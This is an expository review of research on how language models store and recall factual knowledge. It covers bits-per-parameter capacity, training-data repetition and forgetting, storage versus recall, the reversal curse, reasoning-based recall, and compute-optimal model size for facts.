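In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models had 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters but matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. To find out why, they repeated the biography experiment with models of 1 million to 40 million parameters, showing each fact 1,000 times. Models with one loop and models with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

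Looping did improve how well models used what they had learned. In one test, models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing down any steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model got 11.0% right without looping and 92.2% with four loops. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which used as much computation as the looped model, got 34.8%. Looped models also needed fewer examples to answer questions that combine several facts, such as who taught someone's instructor. On MMLU, extra loops helped much more in subjects that rely on reasoning than in those that rely on knowledge.

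This is some of the best evidence for the view, because looping changes the amount of computation without changing the number of parameters. It also shows that general ability can improve without any gain in stored facts, which counts against the idea that recall simply follows general capability. However, Zhu and colleagues measured storage only in small models trained on text about invented people, and did not compare looped and ordinary models that had the same loss.

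### What 7 billion parameters could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store

7 × 10⁹ × 2 = 14 billion bits

or 1.75 gigabytes of pure fact. Allen-Zhu and Li put the English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the non-overlapping content of English textbooks at less than 16 billion. They believe that these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, in which case one fairly small model could hold all of it.

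Their belief is true only if Wikipedia and the textbooks average less than 0.68 bits of fact per word. A sample biography in their paper contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, or 0.88 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would hold 18 billion bits and need a model with 9 billion parameters. Real prose may be more or less dense than an invented biography, but it repeats itself and much of it is predictable. The estimate is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it is too rough to show that 7 billion parameters are enough and 5 billion are not.

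The number of exposures needed is a bigger obstacle. If these books state a fact only once, the model would need 1,000 passes through them to see it 1,000 times. At 1.4 tokens per word, that is about 29 trillion tokens, nearly twice the training text of Llama 3 8B. With 100 exposures, the model would store 7 billion bits, or only about 350 million if seven eighths of its training text were unmarked junk. These figures also depend on whether ratios measured in models of up to 500 million parameters still hold at 7 billion.

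### From invented facts to web text

The experiments show that independent facts take up capacity and that a well-trained model stores about 2 bits of them per parameter. They do not show that capacity limits recall in models trained on the web, where conditions differ in several ways.

One difference is the amount of training material relative to the model's capacity. If Llama 3 8B's loss was about 2 nats per token, its 15 trillion training tokens contained roughly 2.9 bits each that the model could not predict, or 43 trillion bits in total. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store only 29 billion bits, less than a thousandth of that total. Most of the 43 trillion bits reflect arbitrary choices of wording that nobody would want the model to remember, so its score on a factual quiz depends on which bits it stores as well as how many.

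Web text also repeats facts very unevenly, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li gave every useful fact in a run the same number of exposures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* tested triples whose frequencies followed a power law and found that the required width grew in much the same way. But every training step included even the rarest fact, so a model could be trained on it up to 40,000 times. The experiment shows that uneven repetition does no harm in itself, but it leaves open what happens to facts that appear five or ten times in training.

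Morris and colleagues' work on FineWeb comes closest to real conditions, but it does not count facts. If many documents give the capital of France, their reference model can predict it too, so it counts as generalisation rather than memorisation. Memorisation can therefore decline without the model losing facts, since the model may lose exact wording but retain the facts that many documents share.

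Test scores are also a poor guide to how many facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that Meta's LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6% on a set of world-knowledge tests, while the version with 7 billion scored 48.9%. With ten times the parameters, the larger model scored only 1.3 times as high, but it could still have stored ten times as many facts if most of the extra ones were too obscure to be covered by the tests.

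Chinchilla and Gopher show that enough capacity does not guarantee good recall. At 2 bits per parameter, Chinchilla could hold 140 billion bits, ten times Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, but it answered only about a third of the Natural Questions. Gopher, which could hold 560 billion bits, did worse. Strict marking probably explains some of the misses, and information from other text may have used much of the capacity. But both models were trained on at most a few passes through Wikipedia, so many of its facts probably had far fewer than 100 exposures.

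The limit is more likely to matter for small models trained on a lot of text. Llama 3 8B could hold about 16 billion bits, barely more than the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks alone. It was trained on more than ten times as many tokens as Chinchilla, so many more facts appeared hundreds of times in its training, but it has only about a ninth of Chinchilla's capacity.

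## The view that repetition in the training data limits factual knowledge

Gopher had room for far more facts than it could recall, and one likely reason is that most facts appeared only a few times in its training text. On this view, a model learns a fact only if it appears often enough during training. Spare capacity does not help a model learn a fact that rarely appears in the text, and more training tokens help only if they repeat the fact.

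### Counting relevant documents

The founding evidence for this view is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

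Models did much better on questions with many relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. That is roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

The researchers found no sign that questions about obscure subjects are inherently harder. People who answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data.

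To test whether the documents caused the recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web dataset. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30% of the dataset, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents in the original dataset, but changed little on those with few because the original model had also done badly on them.

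The experiment shows that models depend on these documents, but it doesn't show how many exposures a fact needs. The counts are also too high. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. *NanoKnow* avoids much of this problem by having a language model check that each document answers the question. Its models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were found in over 50 documents as on those whose answers were found in one to five.

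*NanoKnow* found no such effect at 561 million parameters and suggests that models this small cannot memorise the facts. But these models answered only about 2% of questions even when given a passage containing the answer, so their failure is weak evidence about whether they can memorise facts.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a finer causal test that edits the relevant documents in one stretch of training and then reruns that stretch. Their results support the link between recall and documents that mention both subject and answer, but also show that current methods of finding relevant documents do not fully explain which facts a model learns.

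### Rare facts and larger models

Kandpal and colleagues argue that collecting more web text would not help much with rare facts. If accuracy rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents, a fivefold increase would add only about 7 points. Switching to a different dataset might not fill the gaps either. They ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five datasets, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

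They also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. BLOOM's accuracy on such questions from the Natural Questions dataset rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line gave over 10¹⁸ parameters, although the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Even the lower figure is 5,700 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so neither is a reliable forecast. The estimate also assumes that developers would keep training on the same kind of text.

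Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic about the benefits of size. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On popular subjects, larger models did clearly better. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a person's nationality from their name.

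The two results differ partly because the questions were different. People had searched Google for even the rare questions in Kandpal and colleagues' study, while PopQA includes subjects that hardly anyone looks up. Both results would make sense if larger models could learn somewhat rarer facts but not the rarest, and Mallen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. However, page views are an indirect measure of repetition, because they count readers rather than mentions in the training text.

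### What happens at each exposure

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how models learn individual facts. They wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training of OLMo, whose developers have released its training data and checkpoints. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, either word for word or paraphrased. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the missing words in sentences about these subjects.

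The probability jumped within a few steps of each exposure and then declined. Repeated exposures raised it further because each jump started before the previous gain had disappeared. Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. If R is the share of the gain that remains, then between times t₁ and t₂ after the last exposure

R falls by a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, a was mostly between 0.2 and 0.25, which means the model lost another fifth to a quarter of what it had gained each time the interval since the last exposure grew tenfold.

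The researchers extended this line to zero to estimate how much further training would erase the gain. The table gives their estimates for paraphrased passages. The models had already trained on about 500 billion tokens, and the tests used new wording.

| Parameters | Tokens per training step | Tokens until the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.2 million | 87 billion |
| 1 billion | 4.2 million | 22 billion |
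| 7 billion | 0.26 million | 2.5 billion |

If a fact's exposures are further apart than this, the model forgets each one before the next. Chang and colleagues conclude that it would never learn the fact, however long training lasted. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 8B's, a gap of 87 billion tokens corresponds to about 170 evenly spaced exposures. A longer run with the same mix of text would contain more exposures, but they would be just as far apart. In the quanta theory of Michaud and colleagues, by contrast, a fixed number of exposures is enough, however far apart they are.

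The figures are very uncertain. The researchers followed forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. Their estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the test and the stage of training. They also measured probabilities rather than answers, so they do not know when a fact becomes likely enough for the model to produce it.

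The larger model gained more from each exposure and, in the table's comparison, kept the gain for about four times as long. But versions of the model trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens all gained about the same amount from an exposure. Additional text therefore seems to help recall by supplying more exposures rather than by making the model better at learning facts.

Exact copies produced larger jumps in probability than paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end of the test the gains were similar.

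### Sudden transitions

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that even thousands of exposures may not be enough for a model to learn a fact. They mixed biographies of invented people with web text and varied the model's size and the biographies' share of the tokens.

A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the tokens or less. Above 30%, accuracy began to climb. With 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to about 80% at 40%. When the share stayed fixed, models below a certain size learned almost none of the biographies, and slightly larger ones learned most of them.

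Longer training made little difference below the threshold. The researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens at a 20% share, which exposed it to each biography about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing. A simple lack of room does not explain this, because at 2 bits per parameter the facts would have filled only about a tenth of the model's capacity.

Gu and colleagues explain the result as competition for that capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits, and its loss on web text follows a power law, C + A/M^α. If biographies make up a share r of the text, and p is the frequency of each fact within them, then using one more bit for facts lowers the average loss by

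r × p

Using it for web text instead lowers the loss by

(1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

As long as the second number is larger, the model reaches the lowest loss by storing no facts at all. As M grows, web text offers less and less improvement per bit, until storing the facts becomes worthwhile. All the facts in the experiment were equally common, so they became worthwhile together, which explains the sudden jump. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should then be

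f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The researchers tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared with varying frequency. The predicted exponent was 1.28 and the measured one was 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the popularity a PopQA subject needed for reliable recall also fell roughly as a power of model size, though at different rates.

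In this theory, repetition and capacity are parts of the same limit, because how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it depends on the model's size. The theory also explains why Allen-Zhu and Li's models eventually learned most of the useful facts despite the junk text. The junk consisted of random facts that were too rare to be worth storing, whereas real web text contains patterns that take up capacity the model could use for facts.

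#### Number of exposures or frequency

Other experiments seem to contradict the result with 3,000 exposures. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), 360-million-parameter models learned invented facts quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that even fewer exposures could be enough. They mixed biographies of 20,000 people into a billion tokens of web text, with 1 to 256 exposures per person. Their 42.5-million-parameter model rarely learned facts with eight exposures or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100.

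The results are more consistent when compared by frequency. Ten exposures in a billion tokens is one every 100 million tokens. In Gu and colleagues' long run, 3,000 exposures in 512 billion tokens is one every 170 million. Their 70-million-parameter model began to learn when biographies made up about 30% of the text, with each one appearing about once every 107 million tokens. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the models and training lengths differed. But it suggests that for models this small, a fact has to appear about once every 100 million tokens to be learned, and that many total exposures cannot make up for a much lower frequency.

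Lu and Zhang's main experiment also bears on the view that recall follows general capability. They compared ordinary 16-bit training with training that rounds numbers to 4 bits in most of its calculations. When the two models had the same loss on web text, the 4-bit model needed about 1.2 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. The 16-bit model had not quite finished training at the point of comparison, which probably makes the measured gap too small. The gap is a counterexample to the idea that loss alone determines recall, but it is modest and comes from numerical precision, not from the balance between parameters and tokens.

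Gu and colleagues used their theory to teach models more facts without increasing the share of biographies in the training data. One method was to remove some biographies so that the rest appeared more often. For the 410-million-parameter model, keeping a random half raised accuracy from near zero to 37%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero. The other method was to add very short summaries of real Wikipedia biographies, stating the same facts in fewer tokens. With enough of these summaries, a model learned about 20 times as many facts.

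### A formula with both size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (May 2026) proposed a scaling law that combines the two factors. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad ones such as energy to narrow ones such as biometric voter registration. An automated service, SourceVerify, checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, such as title, authors and year. A language model judged whether the reference was relevant. They multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

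The researchers fitted the law to 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a database of research, and stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

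| Parameters | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

In this formula, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works.

Smith and colleagues justify the formula by comparing signal with noise. A model stores more concepts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. More exposures strengthen a concept's signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. They say the data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

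Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores across the 16 models and 24 topics, and adding topic frequency brings this to 60%. According to the paper's abstract, the two variables explain 74% to 94% within individual model families, but the main text presents those figures as the fit between quality and model size. Each family has only three to six models, so a close fit is weak evidence. The formula also leaves out the number of training tokens, and models of the same size with different training differed in quality by up to 0.23.

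#### Weaknesses of the frequency measure

The number of works on a topic, S, is a poor measure of how often a model sees each fact. A new paper on malaria usually adds another reference for models to learn and only sometimes repeats an old one, so S reflects the number of facts as well as how often they appear. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Because of it, their coefficient for S cannot show how much recall would improve if the same facts appeared more often.

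In this task, the models choose which references to give. For climate change, a model can list ten of the most famous papers out of 1.2 million, while OpenAlex lists only 32 works on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Some of the difference in scores is probably due to this wider choice and not to better memory for the papers on popular topics.

Citation counts come closer to measuring how often a paper's details appear in the training data, because each citation usually repeats the paper's authors, title and year. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This difference supports the idea that larger models need fewer repetitions to learn a fact.

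It is unclear how far the law applies to other facts, because a reference is an exact string of details and the study used only English topics and one prompt. The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four authors checked the service against human reviewers. In 301 ratings, it never accepted an invented reference, though it failed to confirm 17 real ones.

The law's predictions for rare topics are no more certain than Kandpal and colleagues' were. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on dropout prevention, but their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of model sizes used to fit the law.

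### What "more tokens" can mean

Scaling laws count every training token equally, but additional tokens can contain new facts, repeat old ones or state few facts at all. Suppose a dataset of 1 trillion tokens states a particular fact 20 times, and a developer doubles the amount of training text:

| What the second trillion tokens contain | Total exposures to the fact | Average gap between exposures | Facts added |
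|---|---|---|---|
| The same documents again | 40 | 50 billion tokens | None |
| New documents from the same kinds of source | About 40 | 50 billion tokens | Many, mostly rare |
| Text that never mentions the fact, such as computer code | 20 | 100 billion tokens | Few |

New documents give a model more facts to learn, but most of those facts will be rare because ordinary text keeps covering the same subjects. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that even among countries, a few such as the United States and France dominate the training text of OLMo-2-13B, and most of the others appear far less often. A model may therefore gain little from the new facts until later documents repeat them.

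Repeating facts raises the number of exposures, but it shortens the gap between them only if those facts also become a larger share of the text. Developers can do this by training more often on fact-rich sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in the OLMo 2 training data, according to Gu and colleagues. The repeated text also has to suit the questions people will ask. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found that models with 97% accuracy on single facts scored near zero on questions such as when someone's closest friend was born, unless training had included text that combined facts about those people.

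Adding text with few facts to the training data can improve a model's programming or reasoning, but it makes each fact less frequent. In the example, the gap between appearances of a fact grows from 50 billion to 100 billion tokens, past the limit of 87 billion that Chang and colleagues estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model. If that estimate is right, the model would fail to learn a fact it could otherwise have learned, despite training on twice as much text.

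Frequency can only be part of the explanation, though. Chinchilla answered more questions based on Wikipedia than Gopher did, although Gopher was the larger model and Wikipedia made up a larger share of its training text. Chinchilla probably did better because its longer training took it through Wikipedia more than twice as often. Gu and colleagues' theory assumes a model that has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity, and Gopher was far from that point. The total number of exposures to a fact is therefore likely to matter most for large models trained on relatively little text, while frequency is likely to matter most for small models trained on a lot of text.

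## The view that models store facts they cannot recall

A model can store a fact in its parameters and still answer a question about it incorrectly, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model never learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues argue that the leading models' factual errors now come mostly from failing to recall stored facts, rather than from never having stored them. If they are right, a larger model or more training text is not the main remedy.

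### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group.

| What the model gets | Number of questions | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| The Wikipedia text leading up to Paterson's name, either to continue or with a question at the end | 2 | Storage |
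| A short question asking for the bassist, in two wordings | 2 | Recall |
| A short question asking for the band, in two wordings | 2 | Recall in reverse |
| The four short questions again, each with four options | 4 | Recognition |

Each storage question includes a text, typically about 100 words long, that recreates the setting in which the model probably first read the fact but does not contain the answer.

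The researchers asked 13 models every question eight times. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model passed at least one of the two storage questions, and as known if it passed all four short questions. The models answered the short questions both with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. They answered the storage questions without reasoning, so that they had less chance to work out the answer.

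These are the results for six of the models, mostly as percentages of all the facts:

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled | Share of stored facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 24% | 7% | 33% | 37% |
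| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 4% | 29% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 1% | 13% | 6% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall 26% and 34% of them directly, respectively. Even with reasoning, they could not recall 11% and 12%, several times the share they had not stored.

Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma 3 models suggest that larger models both store more facts and can recall a larger share of what they store. The share of stored facts that a model could recall directly rose with size from 6% to 47%. Between the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, the number of facts recalled directly grew by a factor of 3.5. The number stored grew by a factor of 1.8 and the share of stored facts recalled nearly doubled, so better access contributed at least as much as better storage. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that scaling increases what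 a model stores but does not necessarily improve its access to it. The share of all facts that were stored but out of reach did rise with size, but mainly because the larger models had stored more.

The scoring also makes the gap between storage and recall look larger. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. Answers to related questions are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours the researchers' conclusion. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the questions ran in the original direction. About half of its failures of direct recall came only from reversed questions.

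### Popular and rare facts

The researchers also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

The recall gap was clearly larger in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had stored far fewer of the rare facts. Missing knowledge is therefore still a large part of why small models fail on rare facts.

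### Questions in reverse

Language models can often recall a fact in only one direction, a weakness called the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-4, which could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming her son. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists after trillions of training tokens, and attributes this to text repeating some facts more often than others. Its remedy is to train on each text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact.

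In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the questions offered four options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

Experiments with invented people point to a different explanation. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained models on sentences that linked a celebrity's name to a description. These are the scores of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters when the question gave the description and asked for the name:

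| Order in the training text | Producing the name | Choosing the name from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3% | 65% |
| Description, then name | 94% | 27% |

The model could choose some names that it could not produce, and the opposite also happened. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name. A model that has learned only to go from names to descriptions can check each option in that direction, so a correct choice does not show that it has also learned to go from descriptions to names. The fact is in the parameters either way, and the useful remedies are reasoning or text that states the fact in both orders.

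### How reasoning brings facts back

Reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions, even though these have no steps to work through. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts it had not stored. Reasoning also cut GPT-5's gap between original and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Gemma 3 models are not trained to reason, and prompting them to think step by step made their answers less consistent.

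In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps models recall facts, using three models whose reasoning users can switch on and off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model and nearly doubled it in one case, so it did more than slightly raise the probability of answers that were already likely. Reasoning did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones.

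Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, the share of single answers that were correct rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. On questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Repeating the sentence many times helped more than using it once. On SimpleQA Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which the gains shrank.

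Reasoning also helps by bringing up related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right after listing the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. When the model had many attempts, these facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, far more than filler of the same length did. For a single answer, the extra computation may matter more, since ordinary reasoning scored only slightly above the filler, at 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets of questions.

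Recalling related facts can also mislead a model if some of them are false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of answers were right when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, and 26% when at least one was false. Some of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained among answers to the same question.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports that longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of the 14 models tested. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points, and in several models most new errors came from questions they had declined when they reasoned for less time. The paper also points out that reasoning cannot add information about an arbitrary fact that the model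 lacks. All of this fits the idea that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, with most of the benefit coming early.

Training can improve this kind of reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded models for right answers to TriviaQA questions. Scores rose by 9.9% on TriviaQA and 4.2% on Natural Questions, but only 0.6% on the harder SimpleQA.

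### Could the models be guessing?

A model can complete a sentence correctly without knowing the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model could complete with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had used to study recall in GPT-2 XL, and judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts like this.

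WikiProfile's long passages give more clues than a short prompt. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject answers that were easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B could supply only 14% of the remaining answers, so most are not obvious from the text. But stronger models are better at guessing, so testing the leading models on similar passages about events after their training would show how much of the 95% to 98% comes from guessing.

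*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller clue. It took questions that 16 open models had answered wrongly and supplied the first token of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The share was 40% to 50% for all but the three weakest models, regardless of model size.

The first token is also a clue to the answer. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same kind of answer and had about the same probability under the model. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is evidence of some stored knowledge, but the modest margin suggests that the clue explains part of the recovery.

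Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found that a clue helped models recall words much more often than facts. They gave models definitions of English words that the models had failed to name in 21 attempts. Supplying the first letter raised the success rate to 62%, compared with 11% for trying again without it. The same method worked for only 2% of 300 items that tested other kinds of knowledge, including arithmetic. Sok and colleagues' clues were often longer than a letter, and their models had failed only once, so many of the errors that the clues corrected may have been near misses.

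Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge without giving models clues. They trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the internal signals of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones 40% more often on average than the models' own probabilities did, with gains ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Because the gains varied so much between models, the existence of hidden knowledge is better established than its amount.

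### What it implies for scaling

Calderon and colleagues conclude that further gains in accuracy may come less from larger models or more data than from better use of what models already store. This is reasonable for well-documented facts in the leading models. A developer cannot gain much by getting a model to store the missing 2% to 5% of these facts when a quarter to a third are stored but not directly recalled. Reasoning helps models recall them but requires more computation per question. The researchers also suggest adding question-and-answer pairs to the training text.

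But WikiProfile is too easy a test to show whether leading models are running out of capacity. Even its rare facts appear in Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold everything in Wikipedia and English textbooks, so the capacity view would predict that much larger models store nearly all the facts WikiProfile tests. Those models could still store few of the facts that are far more obscure.

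In smaller models, storage is incomplete even for these facts. Gemma 3 27B lacked 23% of them, although at 2 bits per parameter it could hold nearly four times as much knowledge as Allen-Zhu and Li estimate Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Lack of space alone probably does not explain the gap. Other text may have used the capacity, or some facts may have appeared too rarely in the training text. Calderon and colleagues do not separate the effect of the Gemma models' size from that of their training text, so the results cannot show whether a developer should increase model size or the amount of training text.

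Storage and recall may also be less distinct than this view implies. A model might produce a weakly learned fact after 100 words of familiar text but not after a short question, and further exposures could strengthen the fact until the question is enough. That would explain why rare facts are much harder to recall from a question than to complete in a familiar passage. More parameters or more repetition could then improve recall even after a model has passed the test for storage, as the Gemma results suggest.

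## Whether facts call for a larger model at the same compute

At fixed training compute, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens, so the model sees each fact fewer times. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* is the most direct test of which matters more. Roberts and colleagues measured the best split of compute between model size and training tokens separately for factual questions and for computer code. Compared with the best split for general loss, factual questions favoured larger models trained on fewer tokens, while code favoured smaller models trained on more.

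### Separate optima for facts and code

The researchers used the IsoFLOP method, training models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. The models had between 40 million and 8 billion parameters. About 58% of the training documents were rich in factual knowledge, 20% contained code and 22% fell into neither group.

They tested the models on 19 datasets, nine of factual questions and ten of code. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MMLU and SQuAD, a reading test. The researchers measured the loss on the correct answer rather than accuracy. This loss falls whenever a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, even if its first choice is still wrong. They used these losses to find the best model size for each dataset and compute budget.

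To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, they formed their hypotheses on about half of the datasets and then checked them on the rest. On average across the compute budgets, every factual dataset in both groups favoured larger models than general loss did, and every code dataset favoured smaller ones. The check on factual questions was not fully independent, because both groups drew on the same four sources.

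The best model sizes for general loss came from the scaling law that Meta fitted for Llama 3. Roberts and colleagues followed a similar training recipe, but Meta has not released the text it measured loss on. Comparing facts with code is therefore more reliable than comparing either with general loss. Factual questions called for larger models most clearly at the smaller compute budgets.

### Changing the share of relevant text

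The training mix contained almost three times as much knowledge-rich text as code, which could explain the result by itself. If only a fifth of the text is code, a model must train on many tokens to get enough code, so the best split of compute for code will favour more tokens over a larger model.

Roberts and colleagues tested this at their smallest compute budget. They varied the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 82%, training 16 models on each new mix. As the share of text relevant to a skill rose, the loss on that skill fell and the best model size increased. A model could see enough relevant text in fewer tokens, which left more compute for parameters. The best sizes ranged from roughly 250 to 400 million parameters, or 16 to 6 tokens per parameter at this budget.

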